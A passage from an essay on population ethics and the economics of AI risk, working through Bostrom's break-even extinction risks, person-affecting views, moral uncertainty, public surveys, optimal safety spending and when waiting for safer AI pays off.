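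(1 − δ) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any extinction risk below 97.1%. If life after the launch is also ten times as good, the break-even risk is 99.7%, the highest in the paper. If AI adds only 20 years of life of the same quality, it is 33%.

Bostrom has since explained that the 97% figure shows when launching increases life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable. The paper also does not recommend any policy. But readers could easily miss the distinction, since the table containing the figure is headed "Acceptable AI-risk".

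The model also leaves out fates worse than death, which several commenters raised. Such fates are worse when lives are longer. If there is a 5% chance that people live for 1,400 years in a dystopia as bad as ordinary life is good, the break-even extinction risk falls to 87%.

### Discounting and the value of extra years

Bostrom then discounts future years and gives each additional year less value as life gets longer. He mostly reports how this changes the best launch date, but the same formulas give break-even risks for a choice between launching now and never launching.

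| Assumptions | AI raises life expectancy to 1,400 years | AI raises it to 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting, same quality of life | 97% | 33% |
| 3% discounting, same quality | 44% | 15% |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good | 72% | 58% |
| The same, with diminishing value of extra years | 61% | 47% |

A 3% discount rate more than halves the first figure, because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future. Doubling the quality of life raises the figure again. Greater wealth alone could not double it in Jones's model with γ = 2, where an average American's flow utility can rise only from 6 to 7. With that limit, the 72% falls to 52%.

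The last row uses a curvature of 0.26, which Bostrom takes from studies of how people value different lengths of life. Without discounting, someone with this curvature would accept a 40% risk of immediate death to double their remaining lifespan. That seems high, and the studies provide little evidence about how people would value lives of 1,400 years. If 40 more years gave people half the maximum benefit they could get from any lifespan, no extension of life would justify a risk above 50%.

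### Waiting for a safer AI

The comparison between now and never leaves out the option to wait. Suppose the extinction risk is 20% today and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Bostrom's model assumes that 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, which gives the 40-year life expectancy. If society launches after t years, expected remaining life is

E(t) = 40 × (1 − S) + S × (1 − p) × 1,400

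where S is the share of today's people who are still alive and p is the risk at launch.

| Wait | Risk at launch | Still alive at launch | Life expectancy today |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 100% | 1,120 years |
| 8 months | 19% | 98% | 1,121 years |
| 5 years | 12% | 88% | 1,094 years |
| 10 years | 7% | 78% | 1,023 years |
| 20 years | 2.4% | 61% | 844 years |

The best wait is eight months, but it adds less than a year to life expectancy. Waiting five years lowers life expectancy by only 2% and removes two-fifths of the extinction risk. Even people who care only about their own survival can therefore keep most of the benefit if AI is delayed.

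When waiting is possible, launching at once is best only if the risk is below

(m − m₁) / (m + s)

where m is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after it, and s is the rate at which research reduces the risk. In this example the threshold is 19%, far below 97%. If research halves the risk every year, it is 3.4%.

The results depend heavily on the assumed death rate, which is too high for short waits. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or about 0.76% of the world's population. The model's 2.5% is more than three times that because it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. At 0.76%, the threshold for launching at once is 6%, and the best wait in the example is about 11 years instead of eight months. The wait would be slightly shorter in practice because death rates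 rise as people age.

Discounting and quality of life also affect the best time to wait before launching. In Bostrom's version of the example, 3% discounting lengthens the wait from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is twice as good, it is best to launch at once, but if extra years also have diminishing value, the wait rises to about a year. If the gain in quality is large enough, discounting favours an earlier launch, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner.

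Bostrom also expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers have the actual system to study. He therefore suggests building the AI quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). But the rates of progress in these models are assumptions, and the models keep the 2.5% death rate. If ordinary medicine greatly reduced mortality first, longer pauses would be worthwhile. In one scenario with a 50% initial risk, the best pause would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3 years, or to nearly 15 with a lower discount rate.

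### The old, the young and the worse off

An average over everyone alive hides large conflicts of interest. If safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year, someone with a 10% yearly risk of dying should want an immediate launch at any extinction risk below 48%, while someone with a 0.2% yearly risk of dying should want one only below 1.2%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that the AI would bring, so they lose almost nothing by waiting, unless the AI would also make life much better.

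Bostrom accepts that interests differ and argues that giving priority to the worse off (prioritarianism) favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and many of them may not live to see a later one. Suppose a tenth of the population has a 6% yearly death rate and everyone else has 0.17%, which gives an average close to the real one. Giving the first group double weight raises the threshold for launching at once from 6% to 10%.

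We could also give priority to the young, on the view that people who reach about 70 have already had a full life. Bostrom thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year to spend the rest of it in excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that a 30-year-old should accept a greater risk of death for their sake.

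### Children, humanity's future and consent

In a comment on Bostrom's paper, Jan Kulveit objected that counting years of life leaves out what people want for their children and their wish that the world not end. Bostrom replied that concern for relatives may roughly cancel out, since grandparents might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while young people might want an earlier launch for the sake of their parents and grandparents.

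This reply works less well for the wish that humanity continue, because no opposite wish cancels it. Growiec and Prettner find that only purely selfish people would respond to extinction risk just as they do to ordinary mortality. A strict person-affecting planner would see no loss if an AI left everyone alive and healthy but infertile, while most people would surely consider it a disaster. Bostrom left preferences about human survival for possible future work.

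Even a small concern for later generations could change the timing a lot. Another commenter calculated that people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations would wait 11 years in the 20% example, instead of eight months. That wait is best only if they value humanity's future as much as about 2,600 extra years of life for each person alive today. If humanity could otherwise last a million years at its present size, this gives future people about 0.25% of the weight of present people.

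A footnote in the paper says the extinction risk can also stand for the expected share of people killed. The life-expectancy model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as no worse than killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Anyone who cares at all about later generations should think the risk of extinction is worse, and almost everyone would reject even the certain killing. Bostrom answers that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technological progress, and that it would also leave the victims and survivors with very unequal lives. Both points are reasonable, but they are reasons not to rely on expected years of life alone.

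In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticises the paper for counting only people alive today and for considering mainly their well-being instead of their preferences. Häggström doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. The paper also doesn't discuss consent, and Häggström thinks a launch should require agreement from a solid majority of the world's population. Häggström worries that policymakers, or the head of an AI company, might take the calculations literally.

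Bostrom describes the person-affecting view as one part of a more plausible moral outlook, not as a view to endorse on its own. He responds to the question of who should decide with an analogy to surgery, where a patient can make the final choice and still benefit from an analysis of the risks. An AI launch differs from surgery because it would expose 8 billion people to the risk at once, including those who refused.

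People already use this argument to oppose a pause. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) writes that "if no one builds it, everyone dies" and predicts that a pause would probably end the investment boom behind AI progress. Everyone alive today would eventually die, but humanity would not, and the slogan equates those deaths with human extinction.

### People whose existence depends on the choice

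Most policies that affect the distant future also change who will live in it, because a child conceived a month later is a different child. Derek Parfit showed in 1984 that this creates the non-identity problem for person-affecting views. Suppose two equally safe AI systems would both raise the welfare of people alive today to 6.9. The first leads to 90 billion later people at a welfare of 1, and the second to 90 billion different people at 6.9. The first system harms nobody, since the people at 1 would otherwise never exist. A narrow person-affecting view therefore gives us no reason to prefer the second. If the first system raised the welfare of people alive today to 6.91, the view would favour it.

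*A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* lists a growing number of philosophers who accept this kind of conclusion. Others, including Parfit in later work, have developed wide person-affecting views that avoid it by comparing later people even when they are different individuals. The paper argues that person-affecting views still face a dilemma. Wide views, for example, have difficulty with choices made in two steps. If it is permissible to create the people at 1, and later to decline to create the people at 6.9, we can end up with the worse future without having done anything wrong.

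Removing an option can also change how the others rank. If the same 90 billion people would live under either AI system and doing without AI is impossible, they will exist whatever we choose. Their welfare therefore counts, which makes the second system far better. If doing without AI is possible, they would not exist under one of the options, so the formula leaves them out and the two systems tie.

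Including people who will be born whatever we choose adds nobody if immediate extinction is a possible outcome, because then nobody conceived after the decision is certain to exist. But if the choice is between launching in ten years and launching in twenty, about a billion children born in the next ten years would, to a close approximation, exist under both plans, so their interests should count. They have long lives ahead of them and low death rates, which favours a longer wait. A planner who compares launching today with launching in ten years leaves these children out, but has to include them after waiting ten years, so the best date can move later even if nobody learns anything new about the AI. Bostrom mentions a related danger, that each new group of decision-makers might postpone the launch again.

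### A person-affecting test for policy

Governments answer mainly to living people, so an official assessment should show what those people could gain and lose. Counting only people already alive, like using the per-period average, requires no population forecast for future centuries. Unlike that average, it treats early deaths as a serious loss.

But a regulator shouldn't use 97% as a limit on extinction risk. When waiting is possible, the threshold in the worked example is 6% at the current death rate, and even that holds only if AI will nearly abolish ageing. The threshold also depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk, which nobody can yet measure well. An assessment should report results separately for people of different ages, since an average could hide that the young would bear most of the harm from an early launch.

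The criterion is least suitable for choosing between futures that contain different people. A regulator who used it alone could approve an AI that left later generations with lives barely worth living, for a tiny gain to people alive today. Even a regulator who gives no weight to increasing the population should therefore set a separate minimum standard for how well later people live.

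## Deciding when every criterion has a paradox

Each criterion so far leads to some conclusion that most people reject. Impossibility theorems show that philosophers can't find a criterion that avoids all such conclusions unless we give up at least one condition that seems hard to deny.

### Six conditions that conflict

*An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* proves that no complete ranking of populations by their welfare can satisfy all of the following:

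- If two populations are the same size and everyone in the first is better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
- If it is bad to add people who are worse off than everyone else, it is at least as bad to add more people who are even worse off.
- Adding enough people with excellent lives, plus one person slightly below zero, is at least as good as adding the same number of people with lives barely worth living.
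- An equal population is never worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare.
- Adding people with negative welfare is never better than adding people with positive welfare. (This rules out the sadistic conclusion.)
- Some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population with lives barely worth living. (This rules out the repugnant conclusion.)

Total utilitarianism violates the last condition. The average, critical-level and variable-value views violate the fifth, and geometrism violates the fourth. A rule that always favours the worst-off person violates the third.

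An example shows why the conditions conflict. Suppose that 10 billion people at a welfare of 6 are at least as good as any number of people at 0.4, and that a billion excellent lives are enough for the third condition. Now compare four worlds:

| World | Who lives |
|---|---|
| A | 11 billion people at 6, and one person at −0.1 |
| B | 1,011 billion people at 0.2 |
| C | 10 billion people at 6, and 1,001 billion at 0.3 |
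| D | 10 billion people at 6, and a billion and one at 0.4 |

B is at least as good as A. Replacing the person at −0.1 with a trillion people at 0.1 makes the outcome no worse, by the fifth condition. Average welfare is then 0.16, so by the fourth condition, world B, where everyone is at 0.2, is no worse.

C is better than B, because it has the same number of people and all of them are better off.

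D is at least as good as C. D's 10 billion people at 6 are, on their own, at least as good as 1,011 billion people at 0.4. That larger population is at least as good as C, because C is unequal and has a lower average. So the 10 billion alone are at least as good as C. If adding D's extra people doesn't make the outcome worse, D is also at least as good as C. If it does, adding C's extra people is at least as bad, because there are more of them and they are worse off, so D is still at least as good as C.

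Finally, A is at least as good as D by the third condition. Since D is at least as good as C, C is better than B, and B is at least as good as A, A would have to be better than itself.

The proof assumes that we can rank any two populations, which critical-range views deny. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius 2011) proves a similar result without that assumption. It also replaces the ban on the repugnant conclusion with a condition that is harder to reject, which rules out what Arrhenius calls the very repugnant conclusion. Someone could accept the repugnant conclusion and still reject the very repugnant one, because it lets barely good lives make up for terrible suffering. Total utilitarianism implies both. For example, a total utilitarian would accept the same 91% extinction risk as in the rich case for a future with a billion minds at −10 and 7 trillion at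 0.1.

Arrhenius and colleagues suggest that a criterion might satisfy bounded versions of all the usual conditions, and that this may be enough for evaluating policies. In the example, the usual conditions conflict only in worlds with more than a trillion people. Climate policy will never produce such a world, but AI might if it creates digital minds in very large numbers.

### Should the repugnant conclusion rule out a criterion?

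If we have to give up one of the conditions, avoiding the repugnant conclusion is an obvious candidate. In *Repugnant conclusions*, Spears and Budolfson (2021) argue that we can't avoid it anyway. Earlier definitions of the conclusion excluded cases in which some people are unaffected by the choice. Spears and Budolfson include those cases and prove that any plausible ranking implies some instance of the conclusion. Average utilitarianism implies one when the average includes enough animals. With two trillion animals at a welfare of zero, for example, it favours adding a trillion people at 0.1 over adding 10 billion at 6.

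Spears and Budolfson infer that the repugnant conclusion can't help us choose between criteria, since all the plausible ones imply it in some cases. That inference seems a little too strong. A total utilitarian prefers the crowded future to the future without AI regardless of who else exists, but an average utilitarian prefers it only if there is a large enough background population with low welfare. Someone who finds the crowded future repugnant therefore still has some reason to prefer the criterion that recommends it less often.

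The joint statement mentioned earlier, *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), makes the more modest claim that a criterion can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. Its 29 signatories include Ng, who preferred the total view, and Broome, who has defended a critical level. Some signatories accept the conclusion, others are unsure how much it matters, and others doubt that it makes sense. Their agreement doesn't settle which criterion to use for AI, but it means we need a further argument before dismissing the total view's 40% cutoff in the crowded case.

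### Dividing credence among criteria

A planner who can't settle on one criterion could assign each a credence, or degree of belief that it is correct. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, treat the criteria like possible states of the world. They multiply an option's value under each criterion by the credence in that criterion, then add the results to get the option's expected moral value.

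Suppose the planner has 20% credence in the total view and 80% in the per-period average. In the rich case, with people counted in billions,

V(no AI) = 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 6 = 16.8

V(abundance) = 0.2 × 690 + 0.8 × 6.9 = 143.5

δ* = 1 − 16.8/143.5 = 88%

The total view alone gives 91% and the average view alone gives 13%. The 80% credence in the average view makes almost no difference because that view's values are much smaller numbers.

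We could instead set the value of the future without AI to 1 under both criteria. Abundance is then worth 11.5 on the total view and 1.15 on the average view:

V(abundance) = 0.2 × 11.5 + 0.8 × 1.15 = 3.22

δ* = 1 − 1/3.22 = 69%

The cutoff is lower but still much closer to the total view's. Greaves and Ord show that this happens systematically. As the number of people at stake grows, the value of the choice grows without limit under the total view, but the case against that view's preferred option stays bounded under the average, variable-value and person-affecting views. With enough people, the total view therefore determines the ranking even if the planner has very little credence in it.

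With only 1% credence in the total view and no-AI values set to 1, the cutoff is 20% if AI leads to 100 billion people at 6.9, 56% if it leads to a trillion, and 92% if it leads to 10 trillion.

In Greaves and Ord's example, the same effect favours caution. They suppose that humanity will last a million years if it avoids imminent extinction, with 7 billion people born per century. The present generation can reduce the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 if everyone gives up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare. The net benefit of this sacrifice on the total view is 99 times its net cost on a person-affecting view, so a credence of about 1% in the total view is enough to justify it. The large population in that example depends only on humanity surviving, but in the rich case it also depends on deploying the AI, so the total view favours the gamble.

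Critical-level views can also dominate, because they too put no limit on how much the number of people can matter. Splitting credence among several of them has the same effect as putting it all in one view with the average critical level. If the planner splits the 20% equally between critical levels of 0 and 3, they in effect have 20% credence in a level of 1.5. Adding people at a welfare of 1 then counts as making the world worse, so in the crowded case a larger population strengthens the argument against AI.

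One could reject expected moral value because it implies a version of the repugnant conclusion for anyone with any credence in the total view, however small. Greaves and Ord concede that this resembles Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed stranger gets your wallet by promising an enormous reward that you can't quite rule out. But they compare their more realistic cases to home insurance, which is worth buying even if the chance of a claim is under 1%. They think an honest enquirer should probably have at least 1% credence in total or critical-level views. This defence is reasonable when the populations are fairly predictable, but less so when a tiny credence is combined with a speculative forecast of trillions of digital minds.

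### The scale is part of the disagreement

The difference between 88% and 69% comes entirely from how we compare the two criteria. Average utilitarianism measures how good a world is relative to other worlds, but it doesn't specify how many units of average welfare are worth one unit of total welfare. Even the 88% depends on counting people in billions. It would be 91% if we counted them individually and 15% if we counted them in trillions.

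| How the two criteria are compared | Rich case | Crowded case |
|---|---|---|
| Raw values, people counted in billions | 88% | 19% |
| Raw values, people counted in trillions | 15% | No risk is acceptable |
| Future without AI worth 1 on both | 69% | No risk is acceptable |
| Best outcome worth 1 more than the worst on both | 29% | No risk is acceptable |
| Difference between the two options equal on both | 13% | No risk is acceptable |

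Greaves and Ord describe several ways to choose a scale. One is to find something the criteria agree on. Total and person-affecting views agree that benefiting existing people is good, so we can choose a scale on which such a benefit has the same value under both. With 80% credence in the person-affecting view instead of the average, this scale gives 69% in the rich case.

This is harder to do for average utilitarianism. If we make it agree with the total view on the value of raising everyone's welfare in a world of 10 billion people, the cutoff is again 69%. With 100 billion people it is 29%, and neither population is an obviously better choice.

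Another approach is to give each criterion equal influence regardless of what it values, for example by scaling the criteria so that the best and worst outcomes differ by the same amount under each one. In the rich case, this gives a cutoff of 29%, the credence-weighted average of the two criteria's cutoffs. Equalising the statistical spread of the three outcomes instead gives 28%. These scales limit the total view's influence because they shrink its units as the population grows. With 1% credence in the total view, the best-to-worst scale never gives a cutoff above 14%, however many people AI adds.

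The drawback is that the scale then depends on which outcomes we include. If we add a remote possibility of 10 trillion happy people, the total view's value for every other outcome shrinks, even if neither option makes that possibility any more likely. We can't avoid this by using the range across all possible worlds, because total welfare has no maximum and the range would be infinite.

Some philosophers, including Broome, think there is no correct scale. If they are right, expected moral value can't give a cutoff. Others think each planner must choose a scale but that many are permissible. A government that published a single figure such as 69% would therefore be hiding its choice of scale, which matters as much as the credences.

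### Votes and parliaments

The simplest way to avoid the problem of scale is to follow whichever criterion has the most credence. With 80% credence in the average view, the cutoff in the rich case is 13%. But the result depends on how we count criteria. Hurka distinguished six kinds of average utilitarianism, and if we divided the 80% equally among them, each would have about 13% credence. The total view would then have the most credence, and the cutoff would rise to 91%.

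A majority vote avoids that problem if similar criteria vote the same way. It can also include more criteria without putting them on a common scale. Suppose we give one vote each to the five criteria:

- The total view accepts a risk of up to 91% in the rich case.
- A critical-level view with a bar of 3 for new people accepts 86%.
- A variable-value view with K at 10 billion accepts 45%.
- The per-period average and the person-affecting view each accept 13%.

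At least three of the five views approve any risk up to 45%. In the crowded case, only total utilitarianism approves, so no risk is acceptable. The outcome depends on the choice of K because the variable-value view has the deciding vote.

Voting also ignores how much is at stake. At an extinction risk of 14%, deployment loses the vote for the planner with 80% credence in the average view, because it is worth 5.93 on that view, compared with 6 without AI. Yet on the total view, deployment would make the future almost ten times as valuable. Greaves and Ord object to approaches that give no weight to such differences in stakes.

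As a compromise, Bostrom and Ord have suggested imagining a parliament in which each criterion has delegates in proportion to our credence in it, and the delegates can bargain. If the only choice is yes or no, the 80 delegates for the average criterion have little reason to give way, but a third option makes agreement easier. Suppose society could deploy now at a 50% risk, or wait until the risk has fallen to 10% and lose nothing else by waiting. Under the total criterion, waiting raises the value of deployment from 345 to 621. Under the average criterion, the value rises from 3.45 to 6.21, which is better than doing without AI. Both groups should therefore vote to wait, and nobody has to decide how the two criteria's units compare.

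Bargaining is harder to predict when people die during the delay or when delegates can trade votes across many issues. The result then depends on what the delegates would get if they failed to agree, which the planner would also have to specify.

### What the public thinks

A government might also want to know which criteria its citizens accept. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest set of experiments discussed here, nine online studies of 5,776 American adults. The earlier finding about adding miserable people to raise an average comes from one of these studies.

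In one study, most participants did not regard adding people as neutral. The 369 participants imagined adding one person to an empty world or to a world of 10 billion neutral lives, and rated the change from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good. Adding an extremely happy person scored 5.64 in the empty world and 4.74 in the populated one. Adding an extremely unhappy person scored 2.38 and 3.14. Happy additions scored about as far above 4 as unhappy additions scored below it, which counts against the idea that most people think only additional suffering matters.

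This doesn't mean that people want the population to be as large as possible. In another study, 402 participants compared equally happy civilisations. They preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, but slightly preferred one billion to 10 billion. The instructions ruled out overcrowding and shortages, but some comments suggest that participants worried about crowding anyway.

In one study, 461 people compared small and large populations, with welfare measured on a scale where 100 is the best possible life. Some had to answer quickly and others had to reflect first. When average and total welfare favoured different populations, people's answers fell between the two. The table gives the average ratings for happy populations, where scores above 4 favour the larger one.

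| Choice against 1,000 people at 100 | Quick answers | Reflective answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 people at 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 people at 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 billion people at 50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

Reflection moved people towards the total view, but not far enough to make them prefer a billion people at 50. They would probably also reject the crowded future, where welfare falls from 6 to 1.

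Earlier surveys by Spears, which Caviola and colleagues summarise, also found mixed views. Only 46% of respondents thought a larger population with excellent lives was better than a smaller one, and 35% said the same about good lives. Asked about a couple considering another child, nearly 75% thought both the child's possible happiness and possible suffering mattered to the decision, while only 15% thought suffering alone did.

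These answers are fragile. In a study of populations with equal total welfare, only 47% of participants recognised that the totals were equal. Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, praises the research but warns that framing effects are hard to avoid and that some of the results seem contradictory. For example, participants gave happiness and suffering equal weight when considering one added person, but not when judging a whole population. Even when told that the happiness and suffering were equally intense, they thought about 62% of people had to be happy for a population to be better than none.

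Surveys can show that a policy rests on a criterion few citizens share, and they can reveal where people misunderstand the question. They can't show that a criterion is correct, because most people might be wrong, and participants' answers changed when they thought longer. A sample of Americans also doesn't represent the rest of the world, which would share the extinction risk.

We can still roughly compare the answers with the criteria. On average, participants were about indifferent between 1,000 people at 100 and 100,000 at 70. That fits a number weight of about 0.08, which would give a 27% cutoff in the rich case. But with that weight they should also have preferred a billion people at 50, and they didn't. A variable-value view with a ceiling fits both answers better, and if value is already near the ceiling at 10 billion people, the cutoff is near the average view's 13%. This is only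 a guess about the risk participants would accept, because Caviola and colleagues asked about populations that were certain to exist, not about a gamble with everyone's lives.

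## What policy can take from these numbers

A regulator doesn't need to settle on a criterion if all the plausible ones favour the same policy. Kuruc, Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Population Issues in Welfare Economics, Ethics, and Policy Evaluation*, suggest evaluating a policy under both total and average utilitarianism, which treat population size in opposite ways. If the two rank the options differently, analysts can vary the number weight, the critical level and the aversion to inequality, and publish which combinations favour each option.

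### Where the criteria agree

Kuruc and colleagues find that total and average utilitarianism often agree about real policies. In one of their examples, living standards rise while the population shrinks. Suppose welfare per person grows by 1% a year and the population falls by 2% a year. All future welfare adds up to 100 times this year's total, and average welfare per year of life is twice today's level. If the population fell by only 1.5% a year, the total would double and the average would rise to three times today's level. Average utilitarianism therefore also favours the slower decline, because a larger share of people would live in the later, better years.

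Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues (2017) ran this kind of test for climate policy in *Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy*, comparing the two views in DICE, a standard model of the climate and the economy. According to Kuruc and colleagues' summary, governments should cut emissions well below their current path under either view. The results differ more for population. Slower population growth reduces the cost of limiting climate change, but the savings come later under average utilitarianism. Scovronick and colleagues also found that whether slower population growth makes the world better or only saves money depends on the view.

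The AI gamble is a harder case because choosing an acceptable extinction risk is entirely a question of how far to go. Kuruc and colleagues expect less agreement about that than about the direction of modest changes. They also mention a 2020 study of catastrophic climate change by Méjean and colleagues, which found slightly less agreement when human survival was at stake. Kuruc, Budolfson or Spears co-wrote many of the studies they cite, so those studies are not fully independent evidence of agreement.

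If AI only makes people richer, the cutoff in the baseline growth model stays between about 5% and 7% under every criterion, as long as any critical level applies only to new people. The much higher cutoffs depend on longer lives or additional births, whose value differs from one criterion to another.

### How much a delay has to achieve

The criteria disagree less if waiting is an option. Suppose a society could deploy an AI now at a 5% extinction risk, or wait a year while consumption grows at the usual 2%. The table shows how many percentage points waiting must cut from the risk to be worthwhile in the baseline model.

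| What AI does, besides raising consumption growth to 10% | Total view | Per-period average | Only people alive today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Raises the birth rate from 1% to 1.5% | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Halves mortality | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The highest extinction risk at which deployment is worthwhile ranges from 4.9% to 29% in these cases, but under all three criteria it would be worth waiting a year to cut the risk by 0.6 percentage points. The exception is an AI that would make the population grow very fast. If it permanently raised population growth by 1.5 percentage points, a total utilitarian would wait a year only if doing so cut the risk by about 1.5 percentage points.

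Houlden studied pauses in a version of Jones's model where the planner also chooses how long to run the AI. The AI raises growth to 30% and carries a 1% yearly risk. A six-month pause lowers that risk by a twentieth or a tenth. The pause's effect on the value of the future ranged from a loss of about 0.4% to a gain of 3.27%. The pause helped only when extra consumption kept much of its value and either the discount rate was low or the pause achieved the larger reduction in risk.

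Houlden originally calculated that the best length of pause was often zero. In August 2025 Houlden acknowledged an error in the code, which had found local optimums and missed better ones elsewhere. With the corrected code, the best length is above zero in some of those cases. The six-month results may also be too pessimistic. With γ = 2 and a 2% discount rate, a separate calculation gives a gain of about 0.07% even from the smaller reduction in risk.

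All these results assume that safety research reduces the risk at a known rate. Gan points out that nobody has measured this rate, and asks what a regulator can promise without knowing it. In Gan's scenario, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% risk of permanently losing control of it. The regulator wants to cap the monthly risk but can't delay development by more than a year, because a rival might catch up. The regulator can keep both limits only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario's central estimate.

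Gan's proposed policy has the developer first put all its computing power into safety research, then follow its original development path. Because computing power keeps growing, the delayed path takes a smaller share of it, leaving more for safety. If safety research is just productive enough for the policy to achieve both promised results, the risk falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. An 8% risk would still be too high for AI that only makes people richer.

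### Spending on safety

Governments can also pay for safety research while development continues. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones assumes that AI will arrive anyway and asks what share of income, s, a society should spend to make it safer. The best share satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending on reducing it rises by 1%. If effectiveness is 0.01, the risk is 1% and remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption, multiplying the three gives 1.8%, so the society should spend about 1.8% of its income on reducing the risk.

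Jones's full model gives larger numbers. In its baseline, the extinction risk over the next decade is 1%. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

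These figures count only the lives of people who already exist, so they don't depend on the value of creating people. Adding one future generation the size of the present one raises the baseline from 15.8% to 29.5%. If Jones's assumptions are roughly right, nearly every criterion should therefore support substantial spending. The exceptions are views on which the AI future is worse than extinction, such as a critical-level view of the crowded case.

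For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. The weakest part of the calculation is Jones's assumption about how much spending reduces the risk. The calculation also uses an American value of life. With γ = 2, a year of life is worth six years of consumption to the average American but only 2.5 to someone who consumes half as much, so poorer countries should spend a smaller share of their income.

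### When faster technology is safer

Slowing down has its own dangers if existing technologies could already destroy us. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the rate of technological progress that minimises existential risk is usually positive and may be high. The paper separates the state risk of existing technologies from the transition risk of developing new ones, and faster progress limits exposure to state risk by shortening the time spent in each dangerous state.

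Suppose that at today's pace humanity would face a state risk of 0.2% a year for 50 years before better technology made it safe. Developing that technology also carries a transition risk of about 5%, which would double if progress were twice as fast.

| Speed of progress, compared with today | Total risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Half | 20% |
| The same | 14% |
| 1.4 times | 13% |
| Twice | 14% |
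| Four times | 20% |

Faster progress makes people both richer and safer, up to 1.4 times today's speed. If progress stopped forever, a catastrophe would eventually be certain, because the 0.2% yearly risk would never end. If experiments were no more dangerous when run at the same time than in sequence, the transition risk wouldn't depend on speed, and faster progress would always be safer.

Wealth may help too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue in the 2024 version that richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety, so risk could rise at first and then fall, which economists call a Kuznets curve. That pattern depends on governments responding sensibly, though, and Jones thinks we are very likely already spending too little on AI safety.

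The paper's result about stagnation concerns stopping forever, and the case for acceleration assumes that dangerous and protective technologies speed up together. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog's commentary on the paper, therefore goes too far in treating it as an argument against pausing technology in general. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may work better than changing the speed of all research. In the example above, a one-year pause would add about 0.2 points of state risk, so it would reduce total risk if it lowered the risk from AI by more than that. A forum post, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, makes the related point that society could spend more on safety without slowing growth.

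Trying to minimise the chance that a catastrophe ever happens also involves a judgement about whose lives count. Suppose a society faces a 0.01% risk of extinction each year, and could become permanently safe by developing a technology that has a 10% risk of killing everyone. Without the technology, its risk over the next century would be about 1%, but it would eventually be certain to perish. Someone who cares only about people alive today should refuse the technology unless it also greatly improves their lives, but someone who cares equally about all future generations might accept it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note in a presentation of the paper that concern for the short term, rather than the long term, may favour slowing technology down.

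### Why warnings may not lead to action

A government that accepts these arguments still has to persuade people to pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that warnings about extinction can make this harder. People who expect humanity to die out have less reason to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction.

If the extinction risk is 0.1% a year, humanity has a 95% chance of lasting another 50 years. If it is 2%, the chance is 36%, so a project that pays off in 50 years is worth less than half as much. The same reduction in risk is also worth less when the risk is high. At a constant 2% a year, humanity can expect to last 50 more years, and lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points adds less than three years. At 0.2%, it can expect 500 years, and the same reduction adds another 500.

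The paradox applies to dangers that continue year after year, and much less to a one-off AI gamble. If humanity would be safe after surviving the gamble, the future at stake is just as valuable whether the initial risk is 1% or 2%. In Jones's model, raising the risk from 1% to 2% increases the best level of safety spending from 15.8% to 23.2% of GDP.

Growiec and Prettner describe an exception. If people believe that a particular measure will lower the extinction risk, they can both support it and expect a longer future. A government should therefore present a warning about AI together with a specific measure and evidence that it would work. Growiec and Prettner also recommend binding international agreements, which would commit governments to protecting the future even when their citizens become impatient.

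### Comparing the cutoffs with estimates of the risk

Comparing δ* with published estimates of the danger may not settle whether to deploy. Jones cites a survey by Grace and colleagues, published in 2024, of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets. The median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the mean was above 10%. Jones's own benchmark, from March 2025, is a 1% extinction risk over about a decade. The 75% in Gan's scenario comes from a worked example that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in 2026.

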